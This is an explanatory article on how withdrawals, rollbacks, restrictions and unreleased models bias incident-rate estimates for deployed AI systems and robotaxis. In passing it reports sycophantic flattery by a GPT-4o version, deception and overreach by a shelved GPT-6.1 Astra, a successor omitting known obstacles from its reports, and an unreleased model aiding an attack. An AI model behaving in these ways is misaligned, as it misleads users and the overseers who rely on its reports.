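# Informative censoring when estimating incident rates of deployed AI systems

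## Incident rates, exposure and censored records

Informative censoring occurs when observation of a subject stops early for a reason related to the events that would have followed. Biostatisticians encounter it when patients stop attending a clinic, and reliability engineers when a mechanic removes a part that was about to fail. It affects records of deployed AI systems because operators withdraw, restrict or patch the systems that cause trouble, so the most dangerous systems may have the shortest records.

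In an invented example, an operator runs AI-steered robots in five warehouses and follows them for a year. Each warehouse is one deployment, meaning one version of a system at one customer, site or vehicle. An incident is a specified kind of harm or failure, in this case a collision, which the operator counts by a rule fixed in advance.

| Deployment | Months in service | Collisions | Why observation ended |
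|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 1 | The study ended |
| B | 12 | 0 | The study ended |
| C | 12 | 2 | The study ended |
| D | 3 | 2 | The operator withdrew the robots after the second collision |
| E | 1 | 0 | Staff expected an accident and had the robots withdrawn |

The five deployments had 5 collisions in 40 months of service, or 0.125 per month, which is one every eight months. The 40 months are the exposure, the amount of use during which an incident could have occurred and entered the record. The incident rate is the expected number of incidents per unit of exposure. The usual estimate is total incidents divided by total exposure.

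Dividing total incidents by total months weights each deployment by its time in service. A, B and C supply 36 of the 40 months, which leaves only four from D and E, the two deployments that raised concern. A plain average of the five separate rates would be 0.183 per month, almost 50% higher than the pooled rate, mostly because D had two collisions in three months. That average is a poor estimate, since one collision in E's single month would have more than doubled it, but the gap between the two figures shows how little of the exposure comes from the troubled sites.

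### The constant-rate model and its interval

The division of totals rests on a model. In the constant-rate or Poisson model every deployment has the same incident rate $\lambda$, the rate stays the same as the system ages, and incidents in one stretch of service are independent of those in any other. Over a fixed total exposure $T$ the expected number of incidents is $\lambda T$, and the probability of exactly $n$ is

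$$P(n) = e^{-\lambda T}\,\frac{(\lambda T)^n}{n!}.$$

The observed count is most probable when $\lambda = n/T$. *Assessing Product Reliability*, a handbook chapter from the US standards institute NIST, gives the reciprocal of this estimate, total time divided by total failures.

An estimate based on five incidents is imprecise. Applying NIST's table of factors for five failures to the estimate of eight months between collisions gives a 90% interval of 3.8 to 20.3 months, or 0.049 to 0.263 collisions per month. If the true rate were 0.263, forty months would bring 10.5 collisions on average, and a count of five or fewer would occur one time in twenty. If it were 0.049, the average would be about two, and a count of five or more would be just as rare. Across many records, at least about 90% of such intervals will contain the true rate, provided the model holds.

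If there were no collisions in 40 months, the estimated rate would be zero, but the 95% upper limit would be $-\ln(0.05)/40$, or 0.075 per month. This record would therefore be compatible with an average of one collision every 13 months.

The precision of an estimated incident rate depends on the number of incidents, and fleet size affects it only by changing that number. According to NIST, a test in which five of ten units fail is more informative than one in which two of a thousand fail. The relative width of the interval shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of incidents, so halving it takes about four times as many. This makes it hard to estimate rates precisely for systems that operators pull after the first or second incident.

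The interval also accounts only for chance variation. If early withdrawals bias the estimate, a larger fleet will narrow the interval without removing the bias. NIST's limits are exact only for repairable systems that run for a fixed time. Neither D nor E did, so their limits are approximate.

### Choosing the unit of exposure

Months were a convenient unit for the warehouses, but the choice of unit can change which system has the higher rate. Hong, Min and colleagues (2021) studied self-driving cars tested in California from December 2017 to November 2019 in *Reliability Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Systems Using Recurrent Events Data*. They counted disengagements, in which the AI system or the backup driver decides that the human must take over. They report events, miles and active vehicle-months for four manufacturers. The last column below divides their event counts by their active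 vehicle-months.

| Manufacturer | Disengagements | Thousands of miles | Active vehicle-months | Per 1,000 miles | Per active month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 224 | 2,710 | 1,550 | 0.083 | 0.145 |
| Cruise | 154 | 1,279 | 2,079 | 0.120 | 0.074 |
| Pony AI | 43 | 191 | 179 | 0.225 | 0.240 |
| Zoox | 58 | 98 | 280 | 0.593 | 0.207 |

Waymo had the most disengagements but the lowest rate per mile. Per month in service, Cruise's rate was about half of Waymo's, and Pony AI, which had a lower rate per mile than Zoox, had a higher one. The rankings differ because the cars drove different distances. In an active month, a Waymo vehicle covered about 1,750 miles and a Cruise vehicle about 615. The rate per mile is useful for deciding whether to send a car on a given trip, while the rate per month may be better for budgeting staff to review each vehicle's disengagements.

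Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, propose task-hours or tool calls (an AI agent's requests to outside software) as the counterpart of miles for systems that act on a user's behalf. For a chatbot, the natural unit may be the session. Calculating a rate requires a measure of exposure as well as a count of incidents. If one product has forty complaints and another has four, we can't rank them without knowing how much each was used, and for AI systems that figure is often missing.

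The unit of exposure matters even more when use changes during follow-up. Suppose an operator responds to problems with a chatbot by restricting it to a tenth of its users. If the remaining users are similar to those who lost access, incidents per month will fall by about 90% while incidents per session stay the same.

The Californian data also show how far real records can depart from the Poisson model, which predicts that the variance of the counts equals their mean. Pan and colleagues fitted a monthly trend for each manufacturer and found that the ratio of variance to mean was close to 1 for Cruise and Zoox, but 2.03 for Waymo and 2.99 for Pony AI. Standard errors for Waymo and Pony AI therefore need to be about 1.4 and 1.7 times as large as the Poisson ones. Some rates also changed over time, with Cruise's falling by about 7% a month and Pony AI's by about 14%. A Poisson interval is best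 read as a lower bound on the uncertainty.

### Censoring and truncation

A record is censored if observation ends before the period of interest is over, so which records are censored depends on the period chosen. If the operator wants to know about the first year of service, D and E are censored and the other three records are complete. If the operator wants to know about the first three years, all five are censored.

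Censoring A, B and C when the study closes ordinarily does no harm, because the closing date was chosen before any robot started and has nothing to do with what would have happened in month 13. Andersen, Pohar Perme and colleagues (2020), in *Analysis of time-to-event for observational studies*, write that the fact that a patient is still under observation must carry no information about what happens to that patient afterwards. The patients who remain can then represent all those who would have remained without censoring.

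Even a fixed closing date can break this requirement. Andersen and colleagues describe a disease whose outlook improves over the years of a study. Patients diagnosed late do better but have the shortest follow-up when the study closes, so the long records come disproportionately from patients with worse prospects. The remedy is to account for the period of diagnosis. The same problem would arise in a fleet of AI systems in which each release is safer than the last, because everything known about the second year of service would come from the older, less safe releases. An analyst would then have to compare systems within the same release.

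E is different because its staff had presumably seen something, perhaps a robot that braked late, and acted before a collision entered the record. This is informative censoring, also called dependent censoring, in which the time a record ends carries information about the incidents that would have followed. E's actual record is the same whether or not collisions would have followed. If E had run for the full year and had three collisions, the table would show 8 in 51 months, or 0.157 per month. If the staff had been wrong and nothing had happened, it would show 5 in 51, or 0.098.

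That is a general limitation. In *A new perspective on loss to follow-up*, Lawless and Cook (2019) discuss patient registries, including one at a Toronto lupus clinic with more than 1,800 patients, some of whom stop coming. They distinguish the planned end of follow-up from premature loss, and note that censored data alone cannot show whether lost patients fare like those who stay, except under conditions that also cannot be checked. Andersen and colleagues therefore advise recording why each subject was censored. The fourth column of the warehouse table records this reason, without which E would appear only as a short, clean record.

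D illustrates event-dependent censoring, in which the probability of being censored depends on the incidents already recorded. Stopping because of incidents can be legitimate. In what NIST calls Type II censoring, reliability engineers run a batch of units until a preset number have failed, but they choose that rule beforehand and apply it to the whole batch. The operator here withdrew D's robots after two collisions but left C's running after two, so it was following some other rule, which can't be inferred from the counts alone.

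Truncation is selection that keeps some systems out of the data entirely. For example, robots at a sixth warehouse might have had three collisions in a two-week pilot, and the operator might have cancelled the contract before the study began recording. The table would have no row for that warehouse. An analyst knows that E existed and ran for a month, but could not tell from the table that there was a sixth site, and could not correct for its absence by reweighting the other five rows without outside information.

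A milder form arises when a system enters the log late. Suppose a seventh warehouse joined the log after six months of service and stayed until month 12. It contributes only six months of exposure. A collision bad enough to end the deployment in the first six months would have kept the warehouse out of the log, so the log could not include such an incident from those months. Counting all twelve months would halve the warehouse's apparent incident rate. Epidemiologists call this error immortal time bias because it counts time when subjects could not have died, since they had to survive it to enter the study.

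### Intensity, marginal rate and frailty

Let $N(t)$ be the number of incidents in a deployment up to time $t$, and let $C$ be the time when observation ends. For deployment D, $C = 3$ months and $N(3) = 2$. The record contains only the incidents that occur before $C$, and *Pseudo-Likelihood Regression for the Marginal Rate of Recurrent Events* (2026) uses separate symbols for this recorded count and the underlying count.

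The word "rate" can now mean two things. The intensity is the momentary rate of incidents given everything recorded so far:

$$\lambda(t \mid \text{record before } t) = \frac{P(\text{incident between } t \text{ and } t+dt \mid \text{record before } t)}{dt}.$$

In medical papers on events that happen only once, such as death, the same quantity usually goes by the name of hazard. The marginal rate is the average over all deployments, without conditioning on their past incidents:

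$$\mu(t) = \frac{d\,E[N(t)]}{dt}.$$

The marginal rate can be pictured as the slope of the cumulative incident count $N(t)$, averaged over many similar systems. According to *Regression Modeling for Recurrent Events Using R Package reReg* (2021), the intensity specifies the process completely, while the marginal rate gives only the population average.

The two come apart when deployments differ in ways nobody has measured. Frailty is the name for such an unobserved factor, one that makes some deployments more incident-prone than others. The usual model multiplies a common baseline rate by a number $Z_i$ belonging to deployment $i$:

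$$\lambda_i(t) = Z_i\,\lambda_0(t).$$

Hong and colleagues used a model of this kind to ask whether individual test vehicles differed in their disengagement rates.

Suppose that half the warehouses in a large fleet have collisions at a rate of 0.05 per month and half at 0.20, perhaps because some floors are more reflective, and that nobody can tell which are which. The marginal rate is 0.125 per month throughout, and $Z$ is 0.4 or 1.6. A new site's intensity is also 0.125, because it has no record. If the site has one collision in its first month, its intensity rises to about 0.17, because it is now more likely to be one of the high-rate sites. If it instead has no collisions in its first twelve months, its intensity falls to about 0.07. The robots are the same throughout, and the intensity changes only because the observer learns more about which kind of site this is.

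Withdrawal can depend on the same hidden factor as incidents. *Shared Frailty Methods for Complex Survival Data* (2022) reviews medical models in which a patient's frailty affects both the repeated events and the event that ends follow-up. Lawless and Cook work through a case where one unobserved factor raises both the risk of failure and the risk of loss. Similarly, reflective floors could cause both collisions and the near misses that make staff nervous enough to withdraw a system.

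The effect of D's withdrawal on the estimated rate depends on whether the warehouses differ. If all five share one constant rate, D's two early collisions carry no information about its fourth month, and in a large fleet dividing incidents by exposure still gives the right rate. If the warehouses differ, the two collisions mean that D is probably one of the sites with a higher rate, and withdrawing it removes its remaining months from the record, along with any collisions that would have occurred in them. *Nonparametric efficient causal estimation of the intervention-specific expected number of recurrent events* (2024) points out that the standard methods for estimating a marginal rate do not allow for censoring that depends on past events. An operator who pulls a system after an accident causes this kind of censoring, because the incidents affect how long the system is observed.

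## How the record of a deployed system ends

An operator whose AI system causes trouble can switch it off, return to an earlier version, restrict the system to fewer users or functions, or patch it while it keeps running. Developers also replace versions that work well and hold back some systems before anyone outside the company has used them. Each of these decisions leaves a different gap in the incident data. How much the gap matters depends partly on what the decision-makers knew, which can range from one severe accident to a product timetable.

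### Cruise's first million driverless miles

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, ran driverless robotaxis, mostly in San Francisco. The cars covered their first million driverless miles in the fifteen months ending in February 2023. Cruise reported 36 collisions over that distance, including one that led to an injury.

Cruise estimated that human ride-hail drivers in San Francisco had slightly more than 50 collisions per million miles, and concluded that its own cars had 54% fewer. The raw counts give a smaller gap, since the cars' rate of 36 per million miles is only 28% below 50. Cruise had adjusted for its sensors, which register contacts that human drivers would rarely report, some as light as the tap of a hand. The adjustment presumably removed about a third of the 36 collisions.

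With one injury in a million miles, the 90% interval for Cruise's rate under the constant-rate model runs from 0.05 to 4.7 injury collisions per million miles. Waymo, Cruise's main rival, has calculated that comparable human drivers in San Francisco have 3.79 injury crashes per million miles, according to Understanding AI's *New data shows Waymo crashes a lot less than human drivers*. That figure falls within the interval, so Cruise's injury count was too small to rule out a rate as high as that of human drivers. Cruise also claimed 73% fewer collisions with a meaningful risk of injury, but that category includes collisions in which nobody was hurt.

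The million miles covered multiple versions of the system. Cruise had made fourteen major software releases since its first driverless ride, an average of about 71,000 miles and between two and three collisions per release. The fleet accumulated its most recent 100,000 miles seven times faster than its first 100,000, so later releases could account for much more of the total than early ones.

Cruise made at least one software change in direct response to an incident. Someone was injured when a Cruise car turned left across the path of a speeding driver. The police held the other driver responsible, but Cruise made its software more defensive and issued a voluntary recall. After a patch like this, the fleet keeps accumulating miles, but with a changed system. Analyzing the fourteen releases separately leaves too few collisions in each to compare them, while treating the fleet as one system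 gives a single long record whose underlying rate may have changed several times.

### The suspension of October 2023

Cruise's driving record grew more slowly before it ended. In August 2023, after a Cruise car struck a fire truck, California cut the number of driverless cars the company could run in San Francisco from 300 to 150 (NACS, *Cruise Self-Driving Cars Suspended in San Francisco*, 2023). Halving a fleet roughly halves the miles it drives each month, so estimating the incident rate per mile with the same precision takes about twice as long.

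Cruise also updated its software after two incidents with emergency vehicles, so that its cars would slow down when they detected a siren and better predict what an emergency vehicle would do. According to Government Fleet's *California DMV Removes Cruise's Driverless Vehicle Testing Permits* (2023), this update was still recent when the state suspended the company's permits. The updated cars therefore had little time to build up a driverless record of their own.

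On 2 October 2023 a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi could not stop in time and came to rest on top of her, according to Fox Business' *California suspends Cruise's autonomous robotaxis*. It also dragged her about 20 feet, according to Understanding AI.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's permits for driverless testing and deployment on 24 October 2023. Its *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) lists the legal grounds, which include findings that the vehicles were not safe for public operation and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. KQED reported that the company had failed to disclose the full details of the 2 October collision. Cruise paused its driverless cars in San Francisco and then suspended driverless operations nationwide. In December 2024, General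 Motors announced that it would stop funding the robotaxi business, citing the cost of expanding it and growing competition.

Cruise's driverless miles and reported crashes up to October 2023 remain available, although the misrepresentation finding gives some reason to doubt that the company's reporting was complete. There are no data on how the driverless cars would have performed after the suspension. Cruise kept its permit for testing with a safety driver, but supervised driving can't replace the missing data, because the human can prevent a crash that the software would have caused.

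A single collision led to the withdrawal of all of Cruise's driverless cars, which ended the records even of those that had never hit anything. The collision was still relevant to those cars, because they ran similar software and might have behaved the same way in the same situation. The withdrawal also left no Cruise car in driverless service to represent the withdrawn ones, which is an obstacle for methods that reweight the systems still running.

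The number of collisions would have been a poor predictor of when the suspension would come. Cruise had 36 collisions in its first million miles and kept its permits. The collision of 2 October differed in how badly it injured someone and in how the company disclosed it. A model used to explain the withdrawal from past incidents would need data on both injury severity and disclosure, which a log of crash counts doesn't include.

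The reason a company gives for an exit can also leave out an earlier safety decision. General Motors gave commercial reasons for Cruise's exit in December 2024, but a safety decision had taken the driverless fleet off the road more than a year earlier. A database that kept only the final reason would record Cruise as a business that closed because of costs, and an analyst might wrongly treat its missing miles as unrelated to its crashes.

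### How Cruise's exit changed the industry-wide rate

The companies' own million-mile reports are hard to compare. Waymo's first million miles without a human driver, in California and Arizona, had no reported injuries. Victor, Kusano and colleagues, in *Safety performance of the Waymo rider-only automated driving system*, counted two collisions comparable to those in a federal database of police-reported crashes in which at least one vehicle needed towing. Cruise's 36 collisions include much lighter contacts, so comparing 2 with 36 would greatly exaggerate the difference.

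*Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) compares both companies in San Francisco using mileage and crash reports filed with state and federal regulators. Cruise appears twice below because it drove under two kinds of permit. The last column is each rate multiplied by the approximate mileage.

| Operator and permit | Driverless miles | Crashes per million miles | Implied crashes |
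|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo, pilot | about 1,000,000 | 14.1 | 14 |
| Cruise, pilot | about 500,000 | 58.6 | 29 |
| Cruise, deployment | about 250,000 | 63.9 | 16 |
| Both companies | about 1,750,000 | 34 | 59 |

Cruise's rate here is well above the 36 per million in its own report. The two figures cover different mileage and may use different counting rules, so they should not be mixed. The comparison with human drivers also depends on which human figure is used. Uber drivers in San Francisco had 15.5 reported crashes per million miles, while two research institutes' estimates for ride-hail drivers, from studies done for Cruise, were 36.2 and 50.5. Cruise's driverless cars had a higher rate than all three.

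Cruise drove about 43% of the total and had roughly 60 crashes per million miles, so the pooled rate is

$$0.43 \times 60 + 0.57 \times 14 \approx 34.$$

If Waymo keeps driving in the same way after Cruise stops, the industry's rate for new miles falls by nearly 60%, to 14 per million, although neither company's cars have become safer. A chart of annual rates would show a sudden improvement.

A cumulative rate falls more slowly, because Cruise's old crashes stay in it. It would be about 27 per million after another million Waymo miles, and about 17 after another ten million. By 2026 Waymo was driving over 4 million miles a week and had passed 170 million in total. At that pace, Waymo takes less than a day and a half to drive as many miles as Cruise contributed to the table. Cruise's San Francisco record now has almost no weight in any industry-wide total.

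The mix of cities changes too when Cruise stops. Understanding AI reports that Waymo had driven 7.1 million driverless miles through October 2023, with three injury crashes, and that 5.3 million of those miles were in the Phoenix area. By Waymo's calculation, human drivers there have 1.29 injury crashes per million miles, about a third of the San Francisco rate. On Waymo's mix of roads, human drivers would have had about 1.92 injury crashes per million miles. Adding Cruise's first million miles, nearly all of them in San Francisco, raises that benchmark to 2.15. Cruise's exit therefore removes both a company with a high crash rate and some of the most difficult roads from the national total. An analyst would have to compare crash rates within each city to separate the two effects.

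### The GPT-4o version that OpenAI rolled back

In April 2025, OpenAI rolled back an update to GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT. The rollback ended the record of that version, but its users stayed on ChatGPT. The version was sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

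OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. Late on Sunday night, after seeing how the model behaved, it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that accompany every conversation, to reduce the problem. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. The update therefore ran at full scale for only about two days before the prompt change and roughly another day after it.

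OpenAI based the decision on early usage, internal signals and user feedback. Before launch, its offline evaluations had looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update in a comparison test had seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no deployment evaluation that specifically tracked sycophancy. It therefore had not counted incidents under a rule fixed in advance, despite a very large number of conversations.

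With stored conversations, a developer could define an incident afterwards and count cases in a sample from the few days the withdrawn version was in service. This would give a rate for flattery, which appears immediately in the text. It would be less useful for measuring the slower harms that OpenAI mentions, such as emotional over-reliance. A user might act on bad advice from that version a month later, when ChatGPT is running a different one. An analyst who assigns each harm to the version in use on the day it occurs would then attribute this harm to the wrong version.

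Other GPT-4o versions had much longer records. OpenAI had released five major updates since launching the model in May 2024, so a version typically lasted around two months. If ChatGPT's use had been constant over that year, the equivalent of four days on the sycophantic version would make up about 1% of the exposure. Even if that version had ten times the incident rate of the others, it would raise the pooled rate by only about a tenth. A yearly average is therefore a poor way to detect a fault that the operator removes within days.

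After the rollback, the users' records continued under the earlier version. The rollback censors the record of the withdrawn version if the analyst follows versions. When the analyst follows users instead, observation continues and the rollback is a change in which version they use, much as when a patient goes back to a previous drug.

### Restriction and routine replacement

OpenAI restricted GPT-6 Astra from its first day in September 2026. The company first gave access to a limited set of organizations and planned to admit paying ChatGPT users and outside developers within days. It kept the model's most powerful cybersecurity functions for a small group of trusted testers (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026). OpenAI imposed this restriction because it had judged that Astra could potentially find and exploit unknown vulnerabilities in well-protected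 systems without step-by-step human guidance. California's decision to halve Cruise's fleet, in contrast, followed a collision.

Under this arrangement, ordinary use of GPT-6 Astra remains observable, as does the testers' use of the restricted functions. But the record doesn't include how often those functions would have caused harm if the general public had used them. A low incident rate among the testers can't supply that figure, because OpenAI chose them for being trustworthy.

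The treatment also varies among people who do have access. In its description of the safeguards, OpenAI says that accounts it assesses as higher risk get a model that refuses a broader range of cybersecurity requests. If those accounts then produce few incidents, the stricter refusals may be the reason, so a low count would not show that OpenAI had misjudged the users. An analyst would need to know which accounts received the stricter treatment and when it began.

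Developers also retire versions in the normal course of business. GPT-6 Astra replaced GPT-5.6 Sol at the top of OpenAI's range, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s new model aces the benchmarks* (2026). After a replacement like this, use of the older model can decline gradually, so that its record has no single end date. If the most demanding users switch first, the remaining sessions will be easier, and the old model's incident rate may fall in its last months for that reason alone.

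A launch date set long in advance would resemble the planned end of a study, but product launches can also follow trouble. Fortune (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol had been involved in a breach of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. This does not show that OpenAI replaced Sol because of the breach, but an analyst should look for evidence about the timing before treating the replacement as unrelated to safety.

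The two models' incident rates would be hard to compare in any case. In OpenAI's tests with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards), Astra refused 91.5% of requests for prohibited cybersecurity help and Sol refused 59%. If cybersecurity incidents became rarer after the switch, the cause might be the new model's training, the limits on its functions or the stricter treatment of some accounts, since all three changed at about the same time.

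### The decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. Its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model had shown high levels of deception and a willingness to go beyond what it was asked to do (Ray 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). OpenAI had planned an October release, and the model had scored poorly on alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend (Jackson 2026, *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*).

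The model had no public exposure and therefore no public incidents, so analysts cannot calculate an incident rate or an upper limit on it. The tests provide some information about the model's behavior, but OpenAI chose the tasks, and a failure rate on those tasks does not convert directly into harms per session. Andrea Baronchelli, a professor of complexity science, said in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* that the information released did not show how likely this model was to cause harm.

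News reports differed on whether the decision was final. NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) described it as a delay, while Jackson wrote that OpenAI was scrapping the release. The difference matters because a delayed model enters the record late, while a scrapped one never enters it. By late November OpenAI had released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. According to the company's summary, quoted in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the successor performed similarly to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations but was more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting on its work.

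A chart of public incident rates by version would therefore go straight from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra, omitting the version that OpenAI considered unsafe to release. This is truncation, and the case is unusual only because OpenAI confirmed that the omitted model existed.

A system that never reaches the public can still cause an incident. According to Fortune, another unreleased OpenAI model, which the company has not named, played a key role in the attack on Hugging Face, and OpenAI has since deactivated it. Outsiders know of the incident but not how much OpenAI had used the model. Adding the incident to a public total and dividing by public use overstates the rate for released systems, while leaving it out omits a real attack from the count. It is better to keep a separate record of incidents during internal use, with its own measure of exposure.

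### Classifying the exits

How an exit should be classified depends on whether the analyst is following a version, a user or a whole industry. Analysts have to make this choice when they apply the categories in the table below to AI systems, because statisticians developed them mainly for patients and machines. A "change of treatment" has roughly its medical meaning, which is that the subject stays under observation but receives something different. A "change in the mix of exposure" means that the pooled data come from a different set of users, places, functions or companies than before.

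| Exit | What stays observable | What is lost | What the decision rested on | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal of a whole fleet (Cruise, October 2023) | Driverless miles and reported crashes up to the suspension | All later driverless miles | One severe collision and the company's disclosure of it | Censoring for each car; change in the mix of exposure for the industry |
| Rollback of a version (GPT-4o, April 2025) | The same users on the earlier version | Later use of the withdrawn version | A few days of usage, internal signals and feedback | Censoring for the version; change of treatment for its users |
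| Restriction (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) | Use by people who have access | Use of the restricted functions by everyone else | Assessed capability | Change in the mix of exposure; change of treatment for accounts with stricter refusals |
| Patch in place (Cruise's emergency-vehicle update, 2023) | Driving after the patch, until the suspension | What the unpatched cars would have done | Two incidents with emergency vehicles | Change of treatment |
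| Commercial replacement (GPT-5.6 Sol, September 2026) | Use of the new model and any remaining use of the old one | Use that the old model would otherwise have had | The launch of a more capable model, possibly with safety concerns as well | Censoring for the old model where its use ends; change of treatment for users who switch |
| Hold before release (GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026) | What the developer discloses about its tests | The entire public record | Poor results on alignment tests | Truncation |

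## Which rate is wanted: in service, under the withdrawal policy, or if kept running

Once an operator can withdraw a system, "incident rate" can mean several quantities, which can differ severalfold even when the records are complete. For example, a system might average 0.5 incidents a month for as long as it runs, with its operator withdrawing each deployment at its first incident. Over a 12-month period of interest, all but two or three of 1,000 such deployments would have an incident, and the average time in service would be two months.

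This system has 0.5 incidents per month in service, from roughly 1,000 incidents in 2,000 months. Under the withdrawal policy, it has about 1.0 incident per deployment over the year, or 0.083 per calendar month. If the operator had kept every deployment running and the rate had stayed the same, there would have been 6 incidents per deployment over the year.

All three figures are correct, and an analyst has to pick one before choosing a correction for withdrawals. For example, giving the remaining deployments more weight to represent the withdrawn ones estimates what would have happened without withdrawals. This weighting would be a mistake if the aim were to count the incidents that happened under the policy.

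The table applies the same policy to a safer and a more dangerous system.

| Incidents per month in service | Average months in service | Incidents in the year under the policy | Incidents in the year if kept running |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 9.0 | 0.45 | 0.6 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 6 |
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 12 |

Withdrawal at the first incident caps the yearly count at one, so doubling the rate from 0.5 to 1.0 incidents a month leaves that count essentially unchanged. If the operator withdrew the system only after a second incident, a system with 0.5 incidents a month would have 1.98 in the year instead of 1.0. The figure per calendar month also depends on the length of the period. It would be 0.083 over 12 months but 0.042 over 24, because the system would be out of service for nearly all the added months.

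### Who would ask for each figure

An operator that keeps ten deployments running at all times and wants to know how many incidents its staff will have to investigate needs the in-service rate. It should expect five incidents a month.

An insurer that covers one deployment for a year should expect about one claim, provided the contract requires the customer to withdraw the system after an incident. If the insurer charges by the month of service, it needs the rate of 0.5 per month, because the cover would last only two months on average.

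A buyer considering the same model can use the first operator's yearly count only if it also adopts that operator's withdrawal policy. A hospital with no other way to do the work might have to keep the system running all year, in which case it should plan for six incidents.

A regulator may need two of the figures. It counts the incidents that happened, about one per deployment, to add up the harm a fleet has done. To decide whether the system may return to service, it needs the incident rate the system would have if kept running.

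### The matching quantities in clinical trials

Drug trials face the same choice when patients stop a treatment or die. Statisticians call the exact quantity an analysis aims to estimate its estimand. ICH (2020), the international council that sets common standards for drug trials, issued guidance on choosing one. The guidance concerns intercurrent events, which happen after treatment begins and change what later measurements mean or make them impossible. *While-alive regression analysis of composite survival endpoints* (2025) lists the guidance's five strategies for handling these events: treatment policy, hypothetical, composite, while-on-treatment and principal stratum.

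The hypothetical strategy estimates the rate that would have occurred without the intercurrent event, which is 6 in the example. The while-on-treatment strategy covers only the period before the event and corresponds to the in-service rate of 0.5.

The treatment-policy strategy uses whatever is measured after an event as if the event made no difference. The ICH guidance, as quoted in *Time-to-event estimands and loss to follow-up in oncology* (2022), generally rules it out for terminal events such as death, because no later values exist. Withdrawal is terminal for a deployment in the same sense, so the strategy generally doesn't suit the count under a withdrawal policy, even though it sounds like the natural match.

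If the analyst follows the customer instead, withdrawal is no longer terminal. *Estimand framework and intercurrent events handling for clinical trials with time-to-event outcomes* (2025) gives treatment switching as a case where the treatment-policy strategy does apply. Suppose each customer in the example goes back to an older system with 0.1 incidents a month. Over the year, the customer can expect 1.0 incident from the new system and 1.0 from ten months on the old one. This total of 2.0 is the consequence of adopting the new system, and estimating it requires continuing to record incidents after the switch.

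The remaining two strategies are less useful here. A composite count would add each withdrawal as an event, giving it the same weight as an incident. The principal-stratum strategy would compare two systems only at sites where both would have stayed in service all year. If systems are withdrawn at their first incident, those sites have no incidents by definition.

For the count of 1.0, statisticians use the mean number of events before a terminal event, an estimand that goes back to Cook and Lawless in 1997. Baer, Strawderman and Ertefaie (2023), in *Causal inference for the expected number of recurrent events*, define it by separating two counts. Let $\tilde N(t)$ be the number of incidents up to time $t$ if the operator never withdrew the system, and let $D$ be the time of withdrawal. The incidents that happen are then

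$$N(t) = \tilde N(\min(t, D)).$$

With a horizon of $\tau$ months, the three quantities are

$$\text{in service: } \frac{E[N(\tau)]}{E[\min(D,\tau)]}, \qquad \text{under the policy: } E[N(\tau)], \qquad \text{if kept running: } E[\tilde N(\tau)].$$

The mean under the policy can be built from two simpler quantities, the probability $S(u)$ that a deployment is still in service at time $u$ and the incident rate $r(u)$ among those that are:

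$$E[N(\tau)] = \int_0^\tau S(u)\,r(u)\,du = \int_0^{12} e^{-0.5u}\times 0.5\,du = 1 - e^{-6} \approx 0.998.$$

If the analyst leaves out $S(u)$, the integral gives 6. Medical researchers make the same mistake when they treat deaths as ordinary censoring and read the result as the average number of events per patient. *Pseudo-Likelihood Regression for the Marginal Rate of Recurrent Events* points out that this overstates the average because it assumes patients go on having events after they die. The paper's example is a pacemaker treatment for heart failure that earlier studies had suggested might increase hospitalizations. A reanalysis of one large trial that properly accounted for deaths reversed that conclusion.

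The calculation alone often doesn't show which estimand the analyst meant. According to *Treatment Effect Quantification for Time-to-event Endpoints* (2017), censoring patients at death can serve both the hypothetical and the while-on-treatment strategies. In the example, dividing incidents by months in service gives 0.5 per month under either strategy. Using this rate to describe the system in service requires no assumption about later months, but multiplying it by 12 to predict how many incidents the system would have had in a full year requires one.

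Baer and colleagues also warn against reporting the mean count alone, since it can be small either because events are rare or because terminal events come early. A system with 0.083 incidents a month that the operator never withdraws has 1.0 expected incident in the year. The system in the example has the same expected count but is almost never still in service at the end of the year. Baer and colleagues therefore define their estimand as the mean count together with the probability of survival.

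In medical trials, patients who die early can have low event counts, and trial methods try not to treat this as a benefit. Withdrawing an AI system early can also keep its incident count low, but preventing further incidents is usually the purpose of withdrawal. The low count is a real reduction in harm, and an operator with a strict withdrawal policy deserves credit for it, though the system does not.

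### What the European Medicines Agency recommends

A consortium of statisticians asked the European Medicines Agency to endorse measures based on repeated events, such as hospitalizations for heart failure. Their request, *Clinically interpretable treatment effect measures based on recurrent event endpoints* (Akacha, Binkowitz and colleagues, 2018), included sketches of four patient histories. The one patient with no hospitalizations had died early in the trial.

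The European Medicines Agency's response depended on how to average rates across patients with different lengths of follow-up. Its *Draft qualification opinion of clinically interpretable treatment effect measures* (2019) gives an example with four patients. Two had no hospitalizations in three years, the third had one in three years, and the fourth had three in a year and a half. The pooled rate (4/10.5, or 0.38 a year) is lower than the plain average of the individual rates (0.583 a year), as with the five warehouses.

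According to the agency, 0.38 is useful to a hospital planning for admissions. A patient who wants to know what to expect while alive would learn more from 0.583, because each of the four is equally likely to resemble that patient. By analogy, an operator planning for incidents across a fleet would want the pooled rate, and a buyer with a single site would want the average across sites.

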